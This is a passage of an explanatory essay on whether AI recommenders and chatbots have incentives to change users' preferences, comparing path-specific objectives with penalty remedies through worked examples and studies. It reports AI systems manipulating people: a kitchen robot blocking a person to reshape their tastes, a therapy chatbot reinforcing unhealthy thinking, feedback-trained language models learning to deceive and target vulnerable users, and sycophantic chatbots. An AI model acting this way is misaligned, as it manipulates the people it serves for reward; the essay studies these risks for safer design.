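| Players buy what they know how to use | Longsword | Mace | Mace |

Both rules fit the data equally well, but the score depends on the last column. Under the second rule, the software predicts that it will sell the mace whatever ranking the designers insert, so it manipulates newcomers exactly as it did before the remedy.

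The underlying problem is *mutual information*, which two variables have when knowing one helps you predict the other. In every case the software has seen, knowledge of maces is a proxy for a high opinion of them, and it remains one when the designers restore the original ranking. Armstrong and Gorman expect this to usually happen. More data might include a few players who learned the mace and kept their ranking, but they are likely to be unusual. One might be an artist who never noticed how powerful the weapons were and bought the mace for its looks, and the software would then plan its approach to everyone based on that artist.

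The team behind the original proposal agreed, in a reply beneath the post, that a system with no incentive to control something may still influence it as a side effect. They renamed their concept the instrumental control incentive to mark the difference. The next person to reply said the problem was more dangerous than that, because a system can learn to act as though it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

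In the mace example, the software still gets credit for the sales predicted from the knowledge that comes with the newcomer's change of ranking. The change is therefore more than an ordinary side effect, because the software is in effect still rewarded for the manipulation. Designers could also mark knowledge as off limits, as another commenter proposed. The commenter added that if they did this for everything a match affects, the software could no longer raise sales at all, and choosing opponents at random would be simpler.

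Farquhar and colleagues add a case that no improvement in prediction would fix. Suppose the content a user finds most interesting, given their present view of the world, would also happen to radicalise them. Say the user values an inflammatory article at 6 and a calm one at 5. An indifferent recommender with perfect knowledge shows the inflammatory article because the user values it more. It would make the same choice if the article had no effect on anyone's views.

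A penalty doesn't automatically prevent this either. If a radicalised user would value the inflammatory article at 10, a value-gap penalty with any weight from 0 to 1 gives it a score between 6 and 10, still higher than the calm article's 5. A distance penalty can rule it out, but if the inflammatory article moves the user's preferences by 0.8 and the calm one doesn't move them, the penalty has to exceed 6.25 points per unit of preference change.

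### Impact incentives

In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) defines *impact incentives*, which describe a system's influence on a variable whether that influence helps the system gain utility or is only a side effect. The chapter on them, which Carey wrote with Langlois, van Merwijk, Legg and Everitt, extends earlier work on instrumental control. For diagrams with a single decision, Carey gives graphical tests that rule out an incentive whenever the diagram alone is enough to do so.

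A diagram will seldom rule out side effects for a recommender. An instrumental control incentive requires a path from the action through preferences to utility. A side effect of pursuing utility requires only that the action affect both preferences and utility, which it can do by separate paths. Nearly all recommenders affect what people like, and any that does its job also affects utility.

A designer can still use a correct diagram to verify that a recommender has no reason to control its users' preferences. But finding out how far the recommender will shift those preferences anyway requires numbers that diagrams don't contain.

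### The kitchen game

Removing the reason for influence is most valuable when a system would otherwise work against a change that a person would make for themselves. Carroll and colleagues give an example in their 2024 paper, based on the cooking game *Overcooked*. A robot and a person share a kitchen. Each dish needs three onions and one plate and earns 25 points, and the person also cares which job they do. Their reward at each step is

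$$R_\theta = \Delta_{\text{score}} + \theta\,[\text{onion delivered}] + (1-\theta)\,[\text{plate delivered}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 when its delivery happens and 0 otherwise. At $\theta = 0$ the person enjoys only carrying plates, and at $\theta = 1$ only carrying onions. Doing a job makes the person like it more, so delivering an onion moves $\theta$ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate moves it halfway to 0.

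Suppose the person starts at $\theta = 0$. If they carry the plates and the robot carries the onions, each dish is worth 26 points to them. If they came to love onions and carried all three onions themselves, each dish would be worth 28. A robot that maximises real-time reward can therefore gain by blocking the plates until the person gives up and starts carrying onions.

Scoring everything by the person's initial preferences reverses the incentive. A dish is now worth 26 points if the person carries the plate and 25 if they carry the onions, so the robot does best if they never develop a taste for onions. Carroll and colleagues imagine the person wandering to the far corner of the kitchen and noticing on the way back that they could drop an onion in the pot with almost no extra effort. That onion would raise the score, but it would also move $\theta$ to 1/2, and because each dish needs three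 onions, the person would then prefer onion work. If the onion is worth a third of a dish, or about 8.3 points, and the change of taste lowers the score of every later dish by one point, the robot gains by blocking the person when at least nine dishes remain.

This is lock-in, which means holding a person to preferences they would otherwise have revised. Here the robot benefits from it. In another of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot learns what a user called Charlie approves of while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. It keeps encouraging those patterns, even though he would have come to question them. This can happen even if the chatbot gains nothing from keeping Charlie as he is, because encouragement scores well by his old standards.

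A full path-specific objective removes the robot's reason to block the onion, because it uses the inserted preferences both to simulate what the person does and to score it. With $\theta$ fixed at 0, the simulated person drops the onion in the pot and then returns to the plates. Letting them do so gains about 8.3 points and loses none later. The robot also has no reason to block the plates, because in the simulation the person never learns to enjoy onions.

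Neither kind of penalty does as well here. The figures that follow leave out the 25 points that the robot and the person earn either way. In the long run, onion work is worth 3 points a dish by the person's new tastes and 0 by their original ones, while plate work leaves their tastes unchanged and is worth 1. With a value-gap penalty of weight $k$, onion work scores $3(1-k)$ a dish, so the robot gains by converting the person to onions if $k$ is below 2/3 and by keeping them on plates if $k$ is above it. With a distance penalty of $w$ points per dish for a complete change of taste, the same switch happens at $w = 2$. Under either penalty, the robot has a reason to control the person's tastes at every weight except the one where the switch happens.

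Even so, the indifferent robot influences those tastes. Someone cooking alone would do both jobs, and after a few dishes their $\theta$ would move back and forth between about 0.47 and 0.93. With an indifferent robot that starts from $\theta = 0$ and always assumes the person's present tastes will last, the person carries only plates, and their taste never changes. If the designers instead insert the tastes of someone cooking alone, the robot takes the plates and leaves the onions to the person, whose $\theta$ then climbs towards 1. The robot gains nothing from either outcome. It divides the work to suit the tastes the designers inserted, and the work the person does then shapes their real tastes.

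### Derek the poet

Derek's AI assistant serves his present preferences by motivating him to become the poet he wanted to be, but this changes his preferences for the worse, and he hates the life. Carroll and colleagues score each step of that life at −10 by the preferences he would then have. Suppose each step is worth 10 by his original preferences, and a step of his ordinary life is worth 0 by either set.

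An assistant that maximises real-time reward leaves Derek alone, because life as a poet scores −10. One that scores by his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because every step scores 10 even though he is miserable. The change in his preferences doesn't raise its score and is a side effect of giving him what he initially wanted.

Under a value-gap penalty of weight $k$, each step as a poet scores

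$$-10(1-k) + 10k \;=\; 20k - 10$$

The assistant therefore pushes Derek into poetry whenever $k$ is above 1/2. At the 2022 weight of 2/3, the score is 3.3. The gap is usually positive because people tend to like what a system has taught them to like. Derek's gap is −20, so subtracting the penalty raises the score for making him miserable. With no penalty, the assistant would not have pushed him into poetry.

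A distance penalty scores the poet's life at −10 minus a penalty for how far his preferences moved, so the assistant leaves him alone whatever the penalty's weight. The weight matters if designers combine a distance penalty with scoring by baseline preferences. The poet's life then scores 10 before the penalty, which has to exceed 10 points per step to keep the assistant from pushing him.

The effect of a path-specific objective depends on how the encouragement works. Suppose the assistant finds Derek a writing course and clears his evenings, and those practical changes are enough to make him a poet. In the edited model he becomes a poet and keeps his old ambition, so every step scores 10, and the assistant goes ahead. Now suppose the assistant gives him pep talks, which work by changing his motivation, and the designers have marked both his motivation and his preferences as delicate. In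 the edited model the talks have no effect, so Derek never writes any poetry and the assistant gains nothing by giving them.

Carroll and colleagues' objection to natural preferences therefore applies to path-specific objectives too if the encouragement works through practical changes. Designers can't avoid it just by drawing the diagram correctly. They could mark Derek's career as delicate too, but then the assistant couldn't help anyone whose ambition would have made them happy.

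The way Farquhar and colleagues update the record of a person's preferences offers some protection. Once Derek hates being a poet, the assistant bases its next decision on that and has no reason to keep encouraging him. But the update helps only after the damage is done, because the assistant's objective never lets it foresee that a plan will change his mind. If he gives up poetry and his old ambition returns, the assistant will push him again.

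| Objective | Kitchen game | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Turns the person towards onions | Leaves him alone |
| Initial preferences, with real behaviour | Keeps the person off onions | Pushes him into poetry and keeps him there |
| Path-specific | No reason to do either | Pushes him, unless the encouragement works only through what designers marked as delicate |
| Value-gap penalty | One or the other, except at $k = 2/3$ | Pushes him if $k$ is above 1/2 |
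| Distance penalty | One or the other, except at $w = 2$ | Leaves him alone |

The kitchen robot changes or preserves someone's tastes because it gains by doing so, and indifference handles that better than either penalty. Derek's assistant gains nothing from changing him, and the distance penalty works better in that case. Both examples are artificial, and they don't show how often real systems resemble either one.

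### Chatbots that learn from approval

Chatbots provide some evidence about this. Carroll and colleagues argue that a language model trained on human ratings may learn to win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. They read *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear, as a documented case of the undesirable influence one would expect from such training.

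Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found support for the first part of this argument. Human raters, and the models trained to imitate them, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Training on such ratings rewards sycophancy directly, but it doesn't necessarily reward changing anyone's preferences, because a rater who already enjoys agreement will give a flattering reply a high mark.

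Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a stronger form of influence in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They found that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users to get better feedback. When only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving well with everyone else. Further safety training, and using another language model to filter out bad replies, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

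The reward clearly drove the manipulation in that study. But a simulated user's approval can rise either because the model changed what the user wanted or because it learned what a susceptible user already wanted to hear. An objective indifferent to preference change would remove only the incentive for the first. The users were also language models with vulnerabilities the researchers had given them, so we can't infer from the study how many real people a chatbot could manipulate this way.

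The same kind of reward also encouraged flattery in a commercial release in 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains why the company withdrew an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The explanation does not establish whether any lasting change in users contributed to the reward.

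*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports experiments with about 1,600 participants. People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic replies more highly and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

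The growing conviction looks like a side effect, because a chatbot can earn a high rating for agreeing with someone whether or not they leave the conversation surer of themselves. But a company that trained its chatbot to increase repeat use would be rewarding it for the greater willingness to return. The same conversation can therefore produce both a side effect and a rewarded change, and what the developer measures determines which is which.

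The chatbot evidence so far shows that training often rewards influence over people's approval, but it is much weaker evidence that training rewards changing what people want. If most of the lasting change is a by-product of flattery that people already enjoy, an objective indifferent to their preferences would still produce that change unless designers also stopped rewarding the flattery.

### What would settle the question

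An experiment could separate the influence that comes from the incentive from the influence that is a side effect of good service. It would compare three systems on similar groups of people. One would use the ordinary objective, one would use a path-specific objective that makes it indifferent to changing what people want, and one would follow a simple default such as random recommendations. The difference in drift between the first two systems would estimate the incentive's effect, and the difference between the second and third would estimate the side effects. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using systems trained with path-specific objectives to study side effects in this way.

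The ordinary and indifferent systems would have to be about equally accurate, since the simulation suggests that accuracy alone increases drift. The experiment would also have to run long enough for the ordinary system to benefit from changing people's tastes. A week might be too short, and the result would then make incentives look less important than they are.

For chatbots, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same conversations. Users would rate the first copy's replies at the end of each conversation. The second copy's ratings would come from a model of what the user approved of beforehand, frozen so that the conversation could not change it. If users' views shifted much less with the second copy, the opportunity to influence the rater was causing most of the shift. If they shifted just as much, changing the rater's mind had not been the source of the reward, and developers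 would have to examine which replies they were rewarding.

Both experiments would have to measure harm as well as drift. An indifferent system might cause half as much drift as an ordinary one and still do most of the harm that the ordinary one does, if the remaining drift was mostly radicalising.

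## Which preference changes should count as acceptable

Calling the remaining drift harmful requires deciding which preference changes are bad. Designers who use a penalty have to make this decision when they name some shifts as safe. A path-specific objective also needs a baseline, because designers have to fill in the preferences a person would otherwise have had, even though part of the appeal of indifference is that it seems to spare them the decision.

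### When the baseline is wrong

Suppose a user's tastes lie at 130° on the circle from the 2022 simulation and would stay there without the recommender. The designers wrongly forecast that the user's tastes would move to 190°. As in that simulation, the best possible item is worth 1. The table shows what three recommenders would do if they could show any item on the circle.

| Objective | Item with the highest score | Its real value to the user | Gain per step from moving the user to 190° |
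|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific | 190° | 0.50 | 0 |
| Value-gap penalty, $k = 2/3$ | about 171° | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| Distance penalty, $w = 10$ | 130° | 1.00 | 5 |

The indifferent recommender gives the worst service because it relies entirely on the forecast, but it gains nothing by making the forecast come true. The distance penalty doesn't distort the choice of items. However, it makes moving the user to the wrong place worth 5 points a step, five times as much as the best item.

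The claim that indifference avoids judging preferences is partly right. Its designers have to guess what someone would have wanted, and a bad guess leads to bad recommendations, which may also shift the user's tastes as a side effect. But they don't have to believe that those preferences are good or that the person ought to have them. A distance penalty uses the same guess as a target for the user's preferences.

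The remedies also differ in how long an error lasts. The baselines that Farquhar and colleagues suggest start from the person's preferences at the time of each decision, so designers can correct a bad forecast at the next one. But the system's earlier influence then becomes part of the baseline. If a recommender shifts someone's tastes by one degree a day as a side effect, those tastes will be 90 degrees from where they began after three months, even though each decision changed them only slightly. The 2022 penalty compares people with where they started, or with where a random recommender would have taken them since then, so it can measure the whole change.

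### Four candidates

Suppose Mina joins a video platform at 16, when she mostly watches prank videos. Her friends later take up cycling, and without the platform she would be a keen cyclist by 20. Most of the platform's videos are about gaming.

| Baseline | Mina's baseline tastes at 20 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Pranks | Growing up |
| Random recommender | Mostly gaming, with some cycling | The bias of the library |
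| System doing nothing | Cycling | Anything better that the platform could have introduced |
| Fully informed user | Unknown | A way to find out |

#### Initial preferences

A record of what Mina liked at 16 is the easiest baseline to obtain, but it goes out of date sooner than any other. *Constructive Alignment* collects evidence of how much people change without AI. Adolescents are unusually sensitive to novelty and to their peers' approval, while older adults give more weight to emotionally meaningful relationships. Hunger and arousal can change what someone wants within hours.

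Short-term changes make it hard to define a preference change. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues mention a person who has just eaten breakfast and doesn't want an assistant to serve another. Existing methods for learning preferences could record this as a change in what the person wants. Designers who use initial preferences therefore have to decide which variations count as changes, and whether "initial" means this morning, the day the person opened the account, or before they had ever used a recommender.

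Researchers studying side effects found a similar weakness in tasks that don't involve preferences. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2019) studied simulated agents in small grid worlds. In one world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who wants to eat it. If designers penalize the agent for every departure from the starting state, it has a reason to take the sushi off the belt, because the meal would change the world, and they call this behavior interference.

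Some researchers have made unchanging preferences the goal. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a model in which people drift towards content they enjoy and away from content they dislike. If $p_t$ is the direction of a user's preferences and $v_t$ the item they see, the next preferences point in the direction

$$p_{t+1} \;\propto\; p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top v_t)\,v_t$$

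where $\eta$ sets how strongly content affects people. Keeping users satisfied is easy in this model, since they come to like what they see. Dean and Morgenstern therefore ask when a recommender can hold preferences approximately still, and show that it can do so under mild conditions on the available content, even if it has to learn the user's preferences as it goes.

The recommender does this by showing the user varied items whose influences cancel out. With $\eta = 0.2$, an item 45° to one side of a user's tastes moves those tastes by about 5°. An item 45° to the other side of the original position then brings them back exactly.

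In the model, only content changes preferences, so keeping preferences fixed removes only the recommender's net influence. But Mina's friends also influence her tastes, so a recommender that kept her tastes fixed on pranks would have to counteract their influence as well as its own.

#### A random recommender

The natural preference shifts in the 2022 paper allow for some change. Carroll and colleagues chose a random recommender because it cannot steer the user, but a random feed still depends on the platform's stock of videos. Mina's feed would be mostly gaming videos. If the company bought more of them, her "natural" tastes would move further towards gaming, even though nothing about Mina had changed.

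This baseline is also difficult to observe. Unlike the simulated users, many real people would give up on a random feed within minutes. A platform would have few records of people who had watched one for months, and those people would be unusual.

#### The system doing nothing

The inaction baseline from the 2024 paper suits an assistant that can stay silent. It suits a recommender less well, because showing users nothing is not a realistic alternative to a feed. Without her platform, Mina might have joined a rival one. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, because a recommender based on upvotes would show it by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

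*Constructive Alignment* proposes choosing the baseline to fit the setting. For educational software, the right baseline may be a human tutor, who also changes what students care about. The paper warns that a no-intervention baseline is a poor guide when a person's existing path is harmful, as with addiction or violence. A penalty for departing from that baseline would also penalize recovery.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues describe another risk, which they call offsetting. In one of their grid worlds, a vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after collecting the reward, the agent can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. An app that earned its reward by helping someone stop gambling could likewise lower a distance penalty by reviving the habit afterwards.

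Designers can prevent offsetting by restarting the comparison at every step, so that "doing nothing" means doing nothing from now on. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe. The path-specific baselines work in a similar way and have the same drawback, which is that an agent that broke a vase yesterday has no reason to repair it today. The other two baselines also have flaws, since comparing with the starting state encourages interference and comparing with continuous inaction encourages offsetting.

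#### A fully informed user

The ideal user behind the random recommender sees all the content there is and controls how their own tastes develop. Philosophers have described similar figures. Carroll and colleagues cite Richard Brandt's judge, who is well informed, imaginative, impartial and calm, and Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who is omniscient. Such a judge could approve of Mina's taste for cycling, or of a taste for something she has never come across.

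There are two ways to learn what such a person would want. One is to put a real person in that position, which is impossible if it takes omniscience. The other is to infer it from people's actual choices, correcting for their mistakes. But to recognise a mistake, we already need to know what the person was trying to do. A weak chess player's moves are consistent with wanting to win but playing badly, and also with wanting to lose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations does not solve this, because behaviour still can't rule out that people are working against their own preferences.

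Knowing the right preferences wouldn't be enough either, because a system that scores every outcome by a single set of preferences can still move the person away from them, as Derek's assistant did when it made him a poet.

### Bob and Diana

All four baselines are attempts to use what people want, or would want, at different times to calculate which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that no such calculation can succeed in general, and they base their argument on the cases of two people, Bob and Diana.

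Bob's AI system can show him conspiracy theories, and Diana's AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out when she is tired. Diana's values are the same as Bob's, and she moves between her two states in the same way as he does.

| State | Value of doing nothing | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before influence; Diana tired | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist; Diana energised | −100 | 100 |

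In each state, a person has a view about the other state. Before he is influenced, Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them. Similarly, when Diana is energised, she wants nudges even for the times when she is tired.

A formula for choosing the best policy uses the possible states, the available actions, the chances of moving between states and the values in the table. These are the same for Bob and Diana, so any formula recommends the same policy for both. If it is right to leave Bob alone and right to nudge Diana, every formula gets at least one of them wrong, and so does any system that has to deal with both kinds of case.

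The eight objectives in the paper bear this out. Adding up people's values at each moment, or judging everything by their final values, favours acting on both Bob and Diana. Using the preferences they would have had without the system favours leaving both alone. So does the most cautious of the eight, which accepts a policy $\pi$ only if every version of the person that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as inaction:

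$$EU_\theta(\pi) \;\geq\; EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the total value the person would expect in cognitive state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. If several policies pass, the system chooses one for which any other passing policy that is better for one version of the person is worse for another. This rule doesn't require anyone to judge which self is the real one. But each nudge leaves tired Diana 110 points worse off than being left alone, so only doing nothing passes. *Constructive Alignment* objects that the rule would probably lead to inaction in many real cases too.

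### How much the argument proves

The logic is sound, since a formula can't give different answers to identical inputs. The premise that the right answers differ is weaker. Carroll and colleagues adopt it only for the sake of argument. In their own assessment of the policies, they mark leaving Diana alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to judge, because ignoring her wishes may be paternalistic. If we accept those verdicts, a formula that leaves both people alone does tolerably well.

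The premise is more plausible in a less comfortable example. Suppose a compulsive gambler has the same numbers as Diana, and his phone can block betting sites. He hates the block while the urge lasts and is grateful for it once the urge is gone. Many people would say that leaving him alone is a serious mistake, and the mathematics is the same as in Bob's case.

Someone could also dispute the numbers and argue that Bob, before influence, should perhaps rate his first conspiracy theory far below −100, since it would make him lose his grip on reality. Under the real-time objective, doing nothing would be the better choice over three steps if that rating were below −170. Over 100 steps, the rating would have to be below −8,900, because the 99 later exposures add 100 points each. Carroll and colleagues reply that if Bob can adjust his ratings to change the formula's result, so can the conspiracy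 theorist he would become, and each could keep adjusting in response to the other forever. The formula needs both selves' ratings to be on a common scale, which nobody has a way to measure.

The most natural reply is that the model omits relevant facts. Conspiracy theories are generally false, and exercise is good for people. Diana presumably chose to install a personal trainer, while Bob never asked to be converted. If designers added variables for truth and consent, the two cases would no longer be identical.

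Carroll and colleagues accept that a complete description might separate the cases, but they doubt that designers could write one for a system as open-ended as a social media feed, which influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics. They also doubt that people's reported values would reflect all the relevant facts, because those reports mix preferences with moods, biases and mistaken beliefs.

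The example proves that preferences alone, however well measured, can't determine which changes are acceptable. It leaves open whether designers could write down the other facts that matter, and truth and consent are not especially obscure. But for each fact they add, there are new pairs of cases that it doesn't separate. If Bob had asked a chatbot to open his eyes to hidden plots, consent would no longer separate his case from Diana's, though truth still would. Now suppose one person asks for a feed that draws them into a religion, and another asks for one that draws them out of a religion. Neither change depends on a fact that anyone could check. To handle every such pair, a designer would need to build into the formula a full moral theory of which considerations count and how much, and the mathematics would only apply that theory.

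### Asking people how they want to change

One answer is to judge a preference change by the affected person's own standards. In *Recognising the Importance of Preference Change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation and stress the importance of *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences, including how they change. For example, a smoker might wish they didn't want cigarettes.

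The model with Bob and Diana cannot express this directly, because each reward function rates what happens in the world and not changes in state of mind. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that reward functions could rate such changes too. If tired Diana gives 150 points to each step that ends with her energised, a nudge is worth $-100 + 150 = 50$ to her, compared with 10 for being left alone. Both versions of Diana now prefer nudging, and it passes even the cautious test. If Bob gives −150 points to each step that leaves him a conspiracy theorist, showing him a conspiracy theory is worth −250. The formula can then treat the two cases differently, based on what Bob and Diana themselves want.

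Relying on meta-preferences is the most appealing solution, but meta-preferences also change, and an AI system can influence them. Once converted, Bob may be glad of the change. A system rewarded for welcome changes could first make people welcome change, which would recreate the original problem with meta-preferences. An indifferent objective could treat meta-preferences as delicate too, but its designers would then need a baseline for them. Fixing them at the start would prevent the manipulation but risk lock-in. Many people also have no meta-preference to consult, because they have never considered whether a music app should alter their taste.

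It also matters when the person is asked. *Constructive Alignment* includes "reflective endorsement" among its limits on what a system may do. The person judges the whole course of events by the preferences they hold at the end, and a policy is acceptable only if their dissatisfaction stays below some threshold. Diana's change would pass this test after her workout, and so would the change in Bob, who ends up wanting more conspiracy theories. On its own, the test therefore allows any change thorough enough that the person ends up endorsing it.

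Even without manipulation, people's approval of a preference change after it happens is weak evidence that the change was acceptable. *Constructive Alignment* cites studies which found that people value an option more after choosing it and value the rejected option less, especially when their original preference was weak. The wording of a question also affects the answer. People view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the probabilities are the same. A designer who surveys users about how their tastes have changed therefore partly creates the opinions the survey records.

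### Judging how a change came about

Another approach is to judge a preference change by the process that produced it. Ammann (2024), in *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change*, argues that human values can be changed and that only some ways of changing them are legitimate. An AI system can then fail people either by causing illegitimate changes or by getting in the way of legitimate ones. Two people may arrive at the same political view, one after reading the arguments on several sides and the other after a feed hid all but one side. Only the first person had a fair chance to direct the change.

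A penalty based on distance can't apply this standard, because it depends only on how far the person ends up from the baseline. Path-specific objectives are better suited in principle, since they already distinguish between routes. A designer could let the system benefit from effects that pass through a person's accurate beliefs and remove any benefit from stirring up anger or craving. This would require separate variables for these routes and an estimate of how much influence travels along each, and experiments often can't provide that estimate. The system would also regain an incentive to change people's minds, though only by the permitted route.

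*Constructive Alignment* offers the most detailed recent attempt at rules of this kind. It describes preferences as having four layers, which are short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values, all of which people form partly through interaction with tools and with one another. A system should then improve the person's well-being within five limits. Two of them are reflective endorsement and a cap on how far the system moves people from a baseline. The other three are:

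- **Inner coherence.** The system should not create too much conflict between the layers, added up over time. An app that encouraged a parent to take on more work to support their family, and so left them no time for the family, would do badly here.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The system should not make people more wrong about facts that shape their preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open, including the option to revise their own preferences.

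Epistemic integrity is the limit that separates Bob from Diana. If $\mathcal{E}(b_t)$ is the error in a belief $b$ at time $t$, then for every belief that influences preferences the rule requires

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})] \;\leq\; \mathcal{E}(b_t)$$

Conspiracy theories would typically make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise wouldn't make Diana's less accurate. The rule applies only to factual errors, not moral disagreements, so it can't be used to choose between gardening and politics, or between two religions. Someone also has to determine what the facts are, which is easier for vaccines than for the likely effects of a tax.

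Inner coherence has a loophole similar to the one in reflective endorsement. Alice, who asked her assistant to help her eat well, feels a conflict between her wish for pizza and her concern for her health. The assistant could reduce that conflict by helping her keep to the diet or by persuading her not to worry. *Constructive Alignment* applies the limits together, so another limit may rule out the persuasion, for example if the reassurance is false. But the paper leaves to future research how to measure conflict or dissatisfaction and where to set the thresholds. For now, the framework is closer to a list of things worth protecting than to a test that a designer could run.

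### Judging by the system's job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role, instead of searching for the right set of preferences. A general-purpose assistant, for instance, should meet the standards of a good assistant. They say the people whom a system affects should negotiate and agree on these standards. They point out that it is unclear what it means to align a system with someone whose preferences change or conflict.

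On this view, Bob and Diana differ because their systems have different jobs. People expect a personal trainer to push them when they are tired, within limits, and would think less of one who never did. They don't expect a news feed to recruit them to a cause. A platform could apply this standard without calculating what Bob would have believed if he had never used the feed.

An AI system's role is most useful for judging acceptable influence when a long-standing human profession has already set expectations for that role. Recommenders have no obvious human counterpart, since a video feed resembles an editor, a librarian and a shop assistant, who all influence people in different ways. Negotiating a standard also leaves the disagreement for the negotiators to resolve. A platform's owners, its users and the users' parents may want quite different things from the same feed, and they would still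 have to decide how much influence is too much.

### Control groups as baselines

Experiments with chatbots already use a practical baseline. Researchers randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot or do something else, and the second group shows how views would have developed without the chatbot.

*Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested something close to the reverse of Bob's story. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed. Some discussed the evidence with a chatbot that tried to change their minds, while a control group talked to the chatbot about an unrelated topic. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months.

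Measured against either initial preferences or the inaction baseline, this would be a substantial shift, and a distance penalty that covered beliefs would apply to it in full. Few people would object to the change, though, because the chatbot gave people evidence and left them less mistaken. The trial could measure the size of the effect, but whether the change is acceptable depends on how it came about.

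Other trials found changes that are harder to defend. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. They were more likely to argue for that side in their posts, and their answers to a later survey shifted the same way. The assistant's role was to help them write, so a standard based on that role would count against the shift even if it was small.

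Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, using 19 language models and more than 700 political issues. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This supports checking accuracy separately from the amount of change, because a developer who measured only how far opinions moved could not tell whether good evidence or many doubtful claims had moved them.

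Choosing a control group means choosing a baseline. The Facebook experiment before the 2018 election compared people who lost access with people who kept it, which comes close to using a baseline where the system does nothing. The sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a less flattering one, so they measured the effect of flattery, not the effect of talking to a chatbot. A trial of tutoring software might compare it with a human teacher. These designs could give different figures for the same product's influence.

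Both remedies need an individual baseline, which randomisation can't supply. A control group shows how people would have changed on average, but nobody can observe the same person with and without the chatbot. The three chatbot trials described here measured beliefs and opinions, which can change without altering what someone wants from life, and followed people for months at most. None compared an indifferent system with a penalised one.

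### Evidence that would narrow the disagreement

A platform could test how much the choice of baseline matters with fairly little effort. It could estimate each user's preferences under every candidate baseline it can simulate, then check how often switching baselines changes whether a new recommender appears to cause a large shift. If the result nearly always stays the same, much of the argument about baselines makes little practical difference. If it often changes, designers could use those cases to identify which assumptions need the most care.

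A longer trial could test whether people's own judgments are a usable standard. Before it began, participants would state which changes in themselves they would welcome and which they would resent. Researchers would then randomly assign them either to use an AI system for several months or to join a comparison group. Everyone would judge how they had changed, once at the end and again after some weeks away from the system, to let its immediate effects fade. Independent raters who didn't know which group anyone was in could check whether people had become better or worse informed.

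If most users judged their changes the same way before, after and later, designers could rely on meta-preferences for most purposes and keep the harder rules for exceptions. Designers would face a more difficult choice if a large group of users dreaded a change beforehand, were glad of it afterwards and had become no worse informed. Those users would be real versions of Diana, and more data about them could not settle whether a designer should side with their earlier objection or their later gratitude.

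## What happens to advice, teaching and other helpful influence

People sometimes want their preferences changed. A good tutor leaves some students liking maths, a therapist may help someone stop wanting to drink, and an honest adviser may talk a client out of a purchase. A remedy for manipulation does more harm if it also prevents this kind of help.

### A tutor under each remedy

Suppose an AI tutor earns points for a student's exam marks and can teach a topic either by drill or through a project. The drill adds 6 points. The project directly adds only 4, but it also makes the student more interested in the subject, and the extra reading that follows adds another 5.

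An ordinary tutor chooses the project, for a total of 9 points. If the designers mark the student's interest as delicate, a path-specific objective counts only the 4 of those points that don't depend on it, so the tutor chooses the drill. The indifferent recommender passed over the "inform" option in the worked example for much the same reason. The indifferent tutor would still choose the project if it added 7 points directly, and the student would come to like the subject as a side effect.

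The designers could instead leave interest off the list of delicate variables. The tutor would then have a reason to make the student more interested, but it could use any method that worked, including constant flattery.

Under a distance penalty, the tutor still gains from inspiring the student, but it loses points for changing the student's interests. If the project shifts those interests by 0.5 units, the tutor chooses it as long as the penalty is below 6 points per unit. The penalty would be the same if the 0.5-unit shift were a craving for the tutoring app's badges.

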